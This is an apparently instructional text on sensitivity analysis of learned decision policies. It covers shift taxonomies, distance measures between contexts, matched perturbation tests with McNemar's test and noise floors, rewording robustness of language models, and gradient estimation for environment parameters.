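# Sensitivity analysis of learned decision policies: how to test and bound their response to small changes of context

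## What it means for a policy to be sensitive to a change of context

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions change. Here the model is a decision policy, which is a rule, usually learned from data, that maps what a system observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. Learned policies schedule computing jobs, steer robots and recommend treatments. People nearly always train a policy in one setting and use it in another, such as a simulator and then a real machine, or last year's patients and then this year's. A *context* is one of these settings, including its cases, observations, dynamics and rewards. A policy is sensitive to a change of context if a modest difference between two contexts greatly changes its actions or performance.

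### A job scheduler as an example

*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) describes Decima, a scheduler for clusters of computers that process large data sets. Jobs arrive over time, and each consists of stages, some of which must wait for others. The cluster has a limited number of executors, the worker processes that run the tasks in a stage.

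The *state* is the full condition of this system at one moment, including every job in the queue and what every executor is doing. The *observation* is the part of the state, possibly distorted, that the policy receives. For each stage, Decima receives five numbers, including the number of tasks remaining, their average duration and the number of executors already at work. Its *action* consists of the stage to run next and a limit on the number of executors for that stage's job. A small neural network (12,736 parameters) scores every runnable stage and converts the scores into probabilities.

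The cluster then moves to a new state. *Transition probabilities*, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; for a scheduler they cover how long tasks run and when new jobs turn up. The *reward* is a number that rates the step. Decima's reward after its $k$-th action is

$$r_k = -(t_k - t_{k-1})\,J_k,$$

where $t_k$ is the clock time of the action and $J_k$ the number of jobs in the system since the previous one. Every job therefore costs one point for each second it spends in the cluster, and a policy that keeps the average penalty low also keeps the average completion time low.

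The *return* is the total reward over an episode, one complete run of the task. Many methods discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of its undiscounted value. Sensitivity measured by a heavily discounted return therefore barely reflects harm that builds up slowly.

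Some researchers use "context" more narrowly, for a quantity that varies between episodes but stays fixed within each one. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) explains that it can affect rewards, observations, transitions or starting states. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares it to the seed or parameter vector that determines a level, and leaves open whether the policy observes it. One such quantity for Decima is the average gap between job arrivals. After training on a mixture of gaps, Decima took a mean of 82.3 seconds to finish test jobs without this average as an input, and 76.6 seconds with it.

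### Which part of the interaction changes

"The new context is different" is too vague to test. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into factors, each of which can change separately:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

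Here $o$ is the observation, and $p(s)$ is a separate source of change only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state. The scheduling examples below are illustrations.

| Part | Factor | A change that a scheduler might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | $p(s_0)$ | The day starts with a backlog instead of an empty queue |
| Observation mechanism | $p(o \mid s)$ | The monitor reports task durations late |
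| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s,o)$ | Engineers round the network's numbers, and two nearly tied stages swap places |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | New machines have slower disks |
| Reward mechanism | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | The operator starts to charge for late jobs |

Wibowo and colleagues divide action errors into two categories. Policy implementation covers changes to the step from learned parameters to chosen action, such as rounding, pruning or different hardware. The dynamics include anything that disturbs the action after the policy has chosen it, such as noise in a motor. An analyst who reports that a policy is "robust to action errors" should say which category the test involved.

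Robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. Training can teach a network to ignore the colour of a table without ever showing it a scene from a different angle, and such training does not constrain how the network responds to a new angle. The effects of two kinds of noise also differed in benchmark results that Wibowo and colleagues assembled. A policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simulated running robot had a return of 5751. This fell to 901 when the testers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its observations, and to 3790 when they added noise of the same standard deviation to its actions. Equal standard deviations need not be equally severe changes, so these figures don't prove that the policy is less robust to observation noise than to action noise.

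Which of two methods is more robust can depend on what changes. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate under hard colour changes, while SGQN lost about 64%. Under hard changes of camera view, PIE-G lost about 81% and SGQN about 43%. Someone who chose between them on the colour test would therefore have picked the less robust one for a setting where the camera might be moved. (The percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published curves.) In their own gridworld experiments, where learning continued after the change, the ranking of methods also depended on what was changed.

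### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Let $X$ stand for everything recorded about a case and $Y$ for its outcome. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a *distribution shift* as a difference in the joint probabilities of $X$ and $Y$ between training and testing. The survey adds that any useful claim must restrict the type and degree of the shift, because no model can cope with a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training data.

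The joint distribution is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change. In a *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the cases change but the distribution of outcomes given each case stays the same. For example, the cluster gets more large jobs, but large jobs behave as before. In a *conditional shift*, cases with the same recorded features turn out differently than before, perhaps because the network between the machines has become congested and no monitor records it.

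Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give a formula that separates the two effects on performance. Write $Z_0(x)$ for the average loss on cases of type $x$ in the old context, $Z_1(x)$ for the same in the new one, and $p_0(x)$, $p_1(x)$ for the share of such cases in each. The overall average loss then changes by

$$\sum_x \bigl(p_1(x)-p_0(x)\bigr)\,Z_0(x) \;+\; \sum_x p_1(x)\,\bigl(Z_1(x)-Z_0(x)\bigr).$$

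The first sum is the effect of the covariate shift with outcomes held at their old values, and the second is the effect of the conditional shift on the new mix of cases.

They imagine a model for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate in hospital A and 83% accurate in hospital B. The same drop can have different causes, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 75% of A's cases are simple, with a 10% error rate, and 25% are complex, with a 30% error rate, which makes 15% errors overall. If B differs only in having more complex cases (35%), errors rise to 17%. They also rise to 17% if B has A's mix but the model errs on 38% of complex cases. In the first scenario B needs to plan for harder patients, whereas in the second the model no longer fits those patients. The two effects can also cancel. If 20% of B's cases are complex and the model errs on 35% of them, overall accuracy is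 85% again, even though the model has become worse for the patients who are hardest to predict.

Monitoring the inputs can't always show which shift has occurred. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) gives the example of a change in annotation guidelines, where the same items arrive and only their labels change, so no monitor of inputs can detect it. Conversely, some detection methods mistake a model's extrapolation errors for a conditional shift. The model makes these errors on cases outside its training *support*, the set of outcomes to which a distribution gives any probability.

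Wibowo and colleagues construct a case in which two changes cancel out in the initial observations. A robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera is mirrored, so "left" still appears with probability 0.7. The distribution of starting states and the observation mechanism have both changed, but the observations reveal this only once the robot moves and its motion appears mirrored.

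The division is harder to draw for policies that act repeatedly than for one-off predictions. A scheduler's choices help determine the queues it receives next, so slower disks change both the outcome of each action and the mix of later observations. A new mix of observed states therefore does not prove covariate shift in the arriving jobs.

### The action, the return and the ranking

An analysis also has to say what it expects to stay put. The action is the most immediate output, and it can jump without much consequence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, tested policies that decide how many copies of a web service to run. Their hand-written rule sets the number of copies to

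$$\lceil \text{current copies} \times \text{CPU}/70 \rceil,$$

where CPU is processor use in percent and the brackets mean rounding up. With three copies at 70% the rule keeps three. At 71% it orders a fourth. In the reward function of the benchmark, before rescaling, an extra copy costs 0.01 per step and a missed service target costs 1, so this jump hardly touches the return. The reverse also happens: a policy may act exactly as before while its return collapses, because the same action now has a different effect.

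Decima's return changed a good deal when jobs arrived at a different rate in training than in testing. Mao and colleagues tested several versions on jobs arriving 45 seconds apart on average. The version trained at that rate completed jobs in 65.4 seconds on average, while the version trained on jobs arriving 75 seconds apart took 104.8. The best hand-tuned heuristic took 91.2 seconds, so the mismatch also reversed the *ranking* of Decima and the heuristic. The spreads are wide (between about 24 and 38 seconds either way), so the exact gaps warrant some caution.

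An operator has to choose a policy to run, so the decision often depends on how the policies rank. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, neither the hand-written rule nor PPO missed any service targets on periodic traffic. On bursty traffic, the rule missed 30.0 targets per run and PPO missed 13.7. Yet the rule cost less than PPO on all six kinds of traffic, so an operator who cares only about cost would see no change in the ranking. Bursts are common in this work. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) examined job records from two large clusters, found the load highly bursty, and warned that a policy that does well in steady phases may fail under sudden congestion.

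### Local, global and worst-case questions

A *local* analysis measures the effect of a tiny change around one context, in effect a derivative. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) approximates transitions and rewards as linear functions of the context around a single training context, then uses the approximation to produce training data for neighbouring contexts. This works where the environment varies smoothly with the context. Where it doesn't, a derivative can miss nearby jumps. For example, with three copies at 60% processor use, the rounding rule above has a derivative of zero, even though its output jumps just past 70%.

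A *global* question is about which factors matter, alone or in combination, over a whole range of contexts. For example, frequent arrivals and slow machines may each do little harm alone, but together they can create a queue that never clears. An analyst who varies one factor at a time will miss this interaction.

A *worst-case* question asks for the most harm that any change of a given size could do. If $P$ describes the old context, $D$ measures the distance between distributions and $J(\pi,Q)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $Q$, the answer is

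$$\min_{Q:\;D(Q,P)\le\rho} J(\pi,Q).$$

The number $\rho$ is the *radius*, and a proven lower limit on this minimum is a *certificate*. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimization, where the goal is to find the decision that does best under the worst distribution in a set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field. Sensitivity analysis holds the policy fixed and solves only the inner problem of finding the worst distribution for it. The strength of a certificate depends on how realistic its set of contexts is. The set should be large enough to include the change that matters, but not so large that it includes contexts too difficult for any policy to pass.

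### Three distances between contexts

Which contexts fall within a given radius depends on the distance measure. Suppose a job fails with probability 0.1 in the old context $P$ and 0.2 in the new context $Q$.

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)| = \tfrac12(0.1+0.1) = 0.1.$$

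It runs from 0 to 1 and treats all outcomes as equally far apart.

*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* averages, over the new distribution, the logarithm of how much likelier each outcome has become:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} = 0.2\ln 2 + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.044.$$

Exchanging the two distributions gives a KL divergence of about 0.037. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that this asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true metric, whereas total variation is. KL divergence also rises sharply when rare events become common. If the failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.101, the total variation is still 0.1, but the KL divergence is about 0.37, more than eight times the original figure.

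*Wasserstein distance* treats probability as a pile of earth and measures the least work that turns one pile into the other, counting both the amount moved and how far it travels:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\kappa} \sum_{x,y} \kappa(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

Here $\kappa(x,y)$ is the probability moved from $x$ to $y$ in a plan that turns $P$ into $Q$, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between the two outcomes. If success is 0 and failure is 1, the optimal plan moves 0.1 of probability over a distance of 1, so the result is 0.1. If failure instead means a delay of 60 seconds, the outcomes are 0 and 60 and the result is 6 seconds. The other two measures are the same in both cases.

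If the new context contains an outcome that the old one gave no probability, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is infinite, and no finite radius in that measure admits the new context. According to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), every distribution in a KL set around a sample must give positive probability to each recorded value. A continuous distribution gives any exact value probability zero, so if the data came from one, the set leaves it out. Wasserstein distance admits new outcomes that lie close to old ones, but the analyst must define "close". *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) argues for total variation distance on the grounds that this definition can be artificial for categories with no natural spacing. A radius of 0.05 is therefore meaningless until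 the analyst names the distance and the distribution it applies to, such as the mix of arriving jobs or the next state after one action.

### The order of work

An analysis begins with a written description of the two contexts, the part of the interaction that differs between them, and the output that must not change too much. Perturbation tests come next because they take little effort and often expose failures early. When the environment has many parameters, ranking their influence shows where to test further. Tests cover only the contexts that somebody ran, so the analyst then computes bounds for altered observations, altered dynamics and a changed mix of cases. For a changed mix of cases, a policy's stability is the smallest distribution shift that raises its average loss above a chosen threshold. If the evidence consists of logged decisions, as it often does in medicine, the analyst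 must also allow for unrecorded causes that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The analyst can compute bounds for a range of radii, where the radius is the largest change a bound covers, but must choose and justify one to judge the policy. Finally, the analyst must look for differences between the contexts that no test varied and no radius covered.

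## Setting up a perturbation test and scoring it

A perturbation test runs one policy in two versions of a context that differ in a single known respect, and compares the results. The analyst first freezes the policy's parameters, its software and the rule that turns its probabilities into actions, because a policy that keeps learning during the test also changes for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. The analyst then chooses which part of the interaction to alter, such as the observation mechanism, and sets several levels of severity. The policy runs one unaltered and one altered episode from each starting situation, using the same random seed (the number from which a program derives its random choices) for both.

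### Matched episodes in a simulated kitchen

*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on GR00T N1.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The four tasks included stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. The researchers varied the lighting, the direction of the outside cameras, the robot's starting position and the sharpness of the images, at three levels each. They ran each task from 20 starting situations under 13 conditions (one of them unaltered), for a total of 1,040 episodes.

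Before altering anything, Wang and colleagues narrowed 16 candidate tasks to the four in which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 unaltered episodes. A policy that nearly always fails can look robust because alterations can barely lower its success rate. For this reason, they left out two other policies, which succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 unaltered episodes. Their results therefore apply to one policy, on tasks it already does fairly well.

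They also set the levels by checking rendered scenes, without running the policy, so they could not choose a severity because it gave a striking result. The cameras turned by up to 2, 6 or 10 degrees, depending on the level. Within each episode, the direction of the turn was the same at every level and only its size increased. As with noise on observations and on actions, the same level of two different perturbations may not be equally severe.

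Seeds need a separate check. When Wang and colleagues left the policy's randomness uncontrolled, repeated runs of an episode produced different action sequences, but the sequences matched when the runs shared a seed. In some simulators a shared seed isn't enough. For example, if a cluster simulator draws job arrivals and task durations from one stream of random numbers, starting one extra task in the altered run changes every later arrival. Giving the arrivals their own stream, or replaying a recorded list of them, prevents this.

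### Outcome changes that cancel

Each matched pair of episodes has one of four results. These are the counts for the smallest camera turn:

| | Success with cameras turned | Failure with cameras turned |
|---|---|---|
| **Success unaltered** | 55 | 4 |
| **Failure unaltered** | 4 | 17 |

The policy succeeded in 59 of 80 episodes either way. The drop in the success rate depends only on the two cells where the outcome changed:

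$$\Delta = \frac{N_{S\to F}-N_{F\to S}}{N} = \frac{4-4}{80} = 0.$$

Here $N_{S\to F}$ counts the successes that became failures, $N_{F\to S}$ counts the reverse, and $N$ is the number of pairs. A 2-degree turn changed the outcome of one episode in ten, which the success rate alone does not show. At the middle level of dimming, 12 of 80 outcomes changed while the success rate rose by 2.5 points. Under the strongest blur, the two measures agreed because all 59 successes became failures and no failure became a success.

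A test should therefore report the *flip rate*, $(N_{S\to F}+N_{F\to S})/N$, next to the net change. The net change matters most to an operator who cares about total output, while the flip rate matters to one who has promised particular customers that what worked before will still work. Wang and colleagues warn against taking a change from failure to success as a sign that the perturbation helped. For a policy scored by its return, the average paired difference corresponds to the net change, and the average absolute paired difference corresponds to the flip rate.

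More severe levels did not always reduce the success rate more. It fell by 18.8 points at the middle camera level, a net loss of 15 episodes, and by 13.8 points at the highest, a net loss of 11. This difference is too small to prove that the larger turn is easier.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how far the robot got before it failed. The middle level of camera rotation and the weakest blur each lowered the success rate by 18.8 points, but 8 of the 22 new failures under blur (36.4%) came before the first subgoal, compared with 4 of 21 (19.0%) under rotation. With so few episodes, this difference is only suggestive. Under the strongest blur, all 59 new failures came before the first subgoal, which suggests that the policy could not begin the task.

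### A significance test for matched pairs

McNemar's test is the standard way to judge whether a net change in paired outcomes could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs in which the outcome changed. If the perturbation has no effect on the success rate, each of these pairs is as likely to change from success to failure as from failure to success.

Suppose a policy runs 200 matched pairs. It succeeds both times in 141 and fails both times in 49. In 9 pairs a success becomes a failure, and in 1 pair a failure becomes a success. The success rate falls from 75% to 71%. The chance of at least 9 heads in 10 tosses is

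$$\frac{\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{10+1}{1024} \approx 0.011.$$

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.021. Someone who ignored the pairing and compared 150 successes out of 200 with 142 out of 200 would get about 0.37 and would probably dismiss the drop as noise.

The same calculation applied to the kitchen results gives p-values below 0.05 in seven of the 12 altered conditions, the seven for which Wang and colleagues report confidence intervals that exclude zero. But running 12 tests makes a false alarm more likely than running one. If the analyst divides the threshold by 12 to allow for this, only three conditions fall below it: the largest displacement of the robot and the two stronger levels of blur. An analyst who plans to test many conditions should say in advance which ones will count.

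### The noise floor

Many policies choose some actions at random, so their outcomes can change with no perturbation at all. If a policy succeeds in a given episode with probability $p$, two independent runs of that episode disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

At $p=0.9$ this is 18%, and at $p=0.5$ it is 50%. The overall success rate doesn't determine the figure. A policy with a 75% success rate might succeed with probability 0.75 in every episode, so that 37.5% of outcomes change between two runs. Or it might always succeed in three quarters of the episodes and always fail in the rest, so that none change. Measuring the figure requires repeating the episodes with fresh seeds before perturbing anything. The resulting rate of disagreement is the *noise floor*, and only a flip rate above it is evidence of sensitivity to the perturbation.

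Shared seeds only partly solve this problem. They make an unaltered run repeatable, but a tiny camera turn can put the robot on a slightly different path, much as a new seed would. The eight changed outcomes in the kitchen show that those episodes were close to the border between success and failure. We would need to know how many outcomes change when only the seed changes before attributing these eight to the cameras in particular.

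Noise turns successes into failures as often as the reverse, so McNemar's test remains valid but needs more episodes. However, noise inflates the flip rate by the full noise floor.

### How many episodes a five-point drop needs

Each matched pair adds $-1$, $0$ or $+1$ to the net change. If a share $\psi$ of the pairs change outcome, the average over $n$ pairs has a standard error of about $\sqrt{\psi/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, the drop must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for $n$ gives

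$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\psi}{\delta^2}.$$

To detect a five-point drop ($\delta = 0.05$), the test needs about 310 pairs if 10% of outcomes change, about 630 if 20% change, and about 940 if 30% change. Without matching, detecting a fall from 75% to 70% takes roughly 1,250 episodes in each context. Matching saves the most episodes when few outcomes change, and the repeated unperturbed runs give a first estimate of $\psi$.

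By this formula, a test with 80 pairs can reliably detect only drops of about 14 points or more when a fifth of the outcomes change. The small net changes under dimmer lighting in the kitchen are therefore weak evidence of robustness. At the darkest level, the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a gain of 7.5 points to a loss of 12.5.

The formula assumes independent pairs, but runs from the same starting situation are not independent. An analyst who treats ten seeds from one situation as ten new situations will be overconfident. When computing an interval by resampling, the analyst should resample whole starting situations with all their runs.

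### Which change hurts which learning method

Wibowo and colleagues, who divided an interaction step into the five parts described above, changed each part separately in one small environment. A learner moves through a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, sees only the cells around it, and must reach a goal. They trained three common algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action from stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which learn from fresh runs of the current policy. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one part and let learning continue. They repeated everything in five independent runs. The table gives average success rates in percent.

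| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| The view shifts by one cell along both axes | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| The obstacles start to move | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| Episodes start on the right side, not at the bottom | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| The network's outputs are rounded | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |
| Steps, collisions and the goal carry new rewards | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |

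DQN ranked first both before the change and when the obstacles moved, but last when the view shifted or the starting side changed. PPO showed nearly the opposite pattern. The shifted view affected it little, and its worst result came when the obstacles moved.

When a policy keeps learning after a change, the right comparison is with an unchanged run of the same length. PPO's success rate rose from 73.3% to 75.6% after the view shifted, but PPO was still improving at that point, so the rise does not show that the shift was harmless. Over the whole experiment, every method did worse with each change than without it.

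The ranking also depends on the choice of score. Wibowo and colleagues combine average success, success at the end and recovery time into one number between 0 and 1. PPO scores higher than DQN under rounding (0.777 to 0.756), although DQN had the higher average success, because DQN's success had fallen to 77.2% by the end. Several gaps between methods are small compared with the variation across the five runs, so the order of methods with close scores isn't very reliable. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* recommends time-series analysis for such experiments, because a brief dip and a lasting decline can produce the same average.

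These results show how well methods relearn, not how well a frozen policy copes. Wibowo and colleagues also report an immediate effect, the difference between the success rates just before and just after the change. But each rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can shift it by at most two points. DQN's immediate drop of 2.0 points under the new starting side is therefore the largest possible, and it means that all five runs failed their first episode after the change. Freezing the policies at episode 250 and running matched episodes would have measured the immediate effect far better.

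### Rewording and irrelevant text for language models

A language model that acts through tools is also a policy, with text as its observation. Natural ways to change that text slightly are to reword the instruction, reorder the options or add irrelevant text. Sensitivity to such changes is more concerning in agents than in question-answering systems because an early misreading can carry over into every later step, as *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out.

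In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times unchanged and with five rewordings, and also renamed or reordered the fields in the tools' data. Changing the data formats had little effect on most models' performance, but sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models.

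The unchanged repetitions mattered just as much, because a single run per wording can't separate the effect of the wording from noise. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcomes still differed between runs, because small numerical differences in the computation can change which word the model picks. Their consistency score for a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. All the models showed low or modest consistency.

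Their score for rewording is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because this is a ratio of averages, a model that newly fails ten tasks but newly solves ten others gets a perfect score. *SecJev* (2026) shows this kind of cancelling. It tests models of four sizes on multiple-choice computer-security questions, with 1,400 reworded questions per model. Rewording lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point for every size but changed between 1.6% and 4.6% of the answers. Accuracy changed most within single tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model fell from 95% to 89% on one set of network data and rose from 88% to 95% on another, yet over all tasks it had only one fewer correct answer. Reordering the options changed 1.2% to 2.6% of answers.

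Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, controlled for noise more carefully. They placed about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of nonsense words before exam questions, and gave eight models each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without. They then estimated how much change random sampling alone would produce and subtracted it from the change they measured. The table shows results, in percentage points, for four models on up to 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

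| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average absolute change per question | Average drop in the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points. Before the correction for noise, GPT-5.5's figures were 4.6 and 20.6, so about half of its apparent instability came from sampling. Selecting the worst-hit questions also introduces bias, because some of them only look bad by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected the worst tenth using half of the runs and measured the drop on the other half, and they still found substantial drops.

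The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation between models of 0.00 on this benchmark. A list of fragile cases from one model is therefore of no use for another, and an operator who replaces the model has to repeat the test. Letting models reason before answering helped, and for GPT-4.1 it reduced the drop in the worst-hit tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points. These results are for single questions, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how such changes add up over the many steps of an agent's task.

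The result also depends on what the analyst counts as an outcome. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports a small pilot with agents built on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose prompts left them largely self-directed. Under every rewording, Llama kept producing files without declaring itself finished, and Qwen kept rereading its material and wrote nothing. Yet the share of Llama's runs that produced a file rose from 53% to between 80% and 100% under two rewordings. The pilot had only about ten runs for each of the eight combinations of model and wording, 80 in total, so the smaller of these shifts could be chance. Broad types of behaviour may well stay stable even when the rates within them change.

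Some scores mix random errors with the effect of the perturbation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a strict accuracy that counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every rewording. A model that is right 95% of the time, with purely random errors, would answer five rewordings all correctly only 77% of the time. The fair baseline is the same score computed on five repetitions of the original wording.

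### Checking that the right answer has not changed

A changed decision counts against a policy only if the perturbation left the correct decision unchanged. Meaningless words added before an exam question are almost guaranteed to meet this requirement, but rewordings are not, because a paraphrase can drop a condition or add a hint.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) shows one way to control for changes of meaning when rewording decision tasks. In one task, for example, a model must decide whether to lead a dog or move a watercolour out of the rain first. The instruction for rewriting the tasks was to keep the same objects, numbers, exposure times and order of options, and to add no new hazard or moral rule. After filtering, 262 rewritten tasks remained. The researchers read 50 of them and found no change of meaning. They also detected no reliable shift in the decisions of four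 models.

If an inspection of 50 randomly chosen paraphrases finds no faulty ones, the true share of faulty paraphrases could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence), which is more than the share of answers that changed in *SecJev*. When changes are this rare, someone has to read every pair in which the decision changed, preferably without knowing which answer came from which wording.

The opposite error is to call a policy robust when it simply ignores its instructions, since such a policy will pass any rewording test. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes conflicting results for robot policies. On the LIBERO-Para benchmark, rewording lowered seven policies' scores by between 22 and 52 points, whereas on LIBERO-Plus such policies largely ignored the instruction. The test therefore needs a control in which the right answer does change, to check that the decision changes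 with it.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) includes both controls. It gave three leading models clinical dilemmas with two options, ten times per version, and measured how often they departed from their usual choice. Across all paraphrases, they departed no more often than when they received the identical text again (p = 0.58). They departed much more often when the researchers reversed the ethical point of the case. This is good evidence that the models respond to content, provided they do not behave differently because they recognise a test. But this pooled result could hide a few cases that are sensitive to wording. It also covers only ordinary paraphrases, not changes an adversary selects for their effect, as in *JevOut* (2026), which searches for harmless-looking background sentences that flip a decision.

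In physical and simulated environments, the corresponding check is whether the task is still possible. A robot that starts 10 centimetres further away may be unable to reach the sink whatever its policy does. Wang and colleagues verified that their altered episodes started in valid states, but an episode can start in a valid state and still be impossible to complete. A human operator or a planner with full knowledge of the simulator can attempt the same episodes, and the analyst can exclude those that neither can complete. When the dynamics change, the best action often changes too, so the fair measure is how far the policy's return falls short of what a good policy could achieve in the new context.

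## Finding which environment parameters matter

A perturbation test measures the effect of a change the analyst has already chosen. But a simulator may have dozens of parameters, such as friction, sensor delay or job arrival rate, which is too many to test in every combination. Ranking them by influence shows which to measure carefully in the new context and which can safely stay fixed.

Let $\theta = (\theta_1,\dots,\theta_p)$ be the environment parameters and $G(\theta,\omega)$ the return of one episode, where $\omega$ stands for all the random numbers used in it. The output to explain is the average return $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G(\theta,\omega)]$, or an average cost. The policy stays fixed throughout.

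Some researchers instead study how the best policy changes with the environment. For example, *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) estimates the derivative of a locally optimal policy with respect to a parameter, in order to adapt the policy to a nearby environment without learning from scratch. The best policy can be sensitive to a parameter that barely affects the reward of a fixed policy. If the reward for action $a$ is $-0.001(a-\theta)^2$, the best action changes by the same amount as $\theta$, but a policy that ignores a small change in $\theta$ loses almost no reward.

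### Three ways to estimate a derivative

The simplest estimate is a *finite difference*. The analyst runs the policy with one parameter slightly raised and slightly lowered, and divides the difference in return by the size of the step:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{G(\theta+he_i,\omega_j)-G(\theta-he_i,\omega_j)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector that changes only parameter $i$, and $h$ is the step. As in the matched episodes of a perturbation test, both runs in a pair use the same random numbers $\omega_j$, a technique called *common random numbers*. If a single return has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the paired returns have correlation $c$, the standard error is

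$$\frac{\sigma}{2h}\sqrt{\frac{2(1-c)}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 10$, $h = 0.01$ and 1,000 pairs, independent random numbers give a standard error of about 22, which would hide most derivatives. If the paired runs have a correlation of 0.999, the standard error falls to about 0.7. A larger step also reduces the noise, but it adds an error from the curvature of $J$ that grows with $h^2$. Common random numbers stop helping when the paired runs diverge, as they do in chaotic systems.

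A *pathwise derivative* applies the chain rule to the simulation itself. Suppose the next state is $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,\theta,\omega_t)$ and the policy chooses $a_t=\pi(s_t)$. With one state variable and one parameter,

$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\pi'(s_t)\right)\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}.$$

Automatic differentiation software applies this recursion through an episode to compute the derivative of the episode's return. The bracket contains the policy's slope, so a policy can damp a disturbance that the uncontrolled system would amplify. If the bracket stays above 1 in size for many steps, the derivative grows exponentially and a few extreme episodes dominate the average.

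Pathwise derivatives fail when a policy switches action at a threshold. Suppose a policy starts a spare machine, at a cost of 1, whenever the backlog exceeds 1. The backlog is $\theta+\omega$, with $\omega$ uniform between 0 and 1. For $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the backlog exceeds 1 with probability $\theta$, so the expected cost is $\theta$ and its true derivative is 1. But in any one episode the cost is either 0 or 1, and an infinitesimal change in $\theta$ almost never alters it, so the pathwise derivative is almost always zero. Averaging over more episodes doesn't correct the error.

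Finite differences still work with this threshold. With $h=0.01$, about 2% of the pairs fall on opposite sides of it. Each of these contributes $1/0.02=50$, so the average is 1, the correct value. But the estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.22 for 1,000 pairs.

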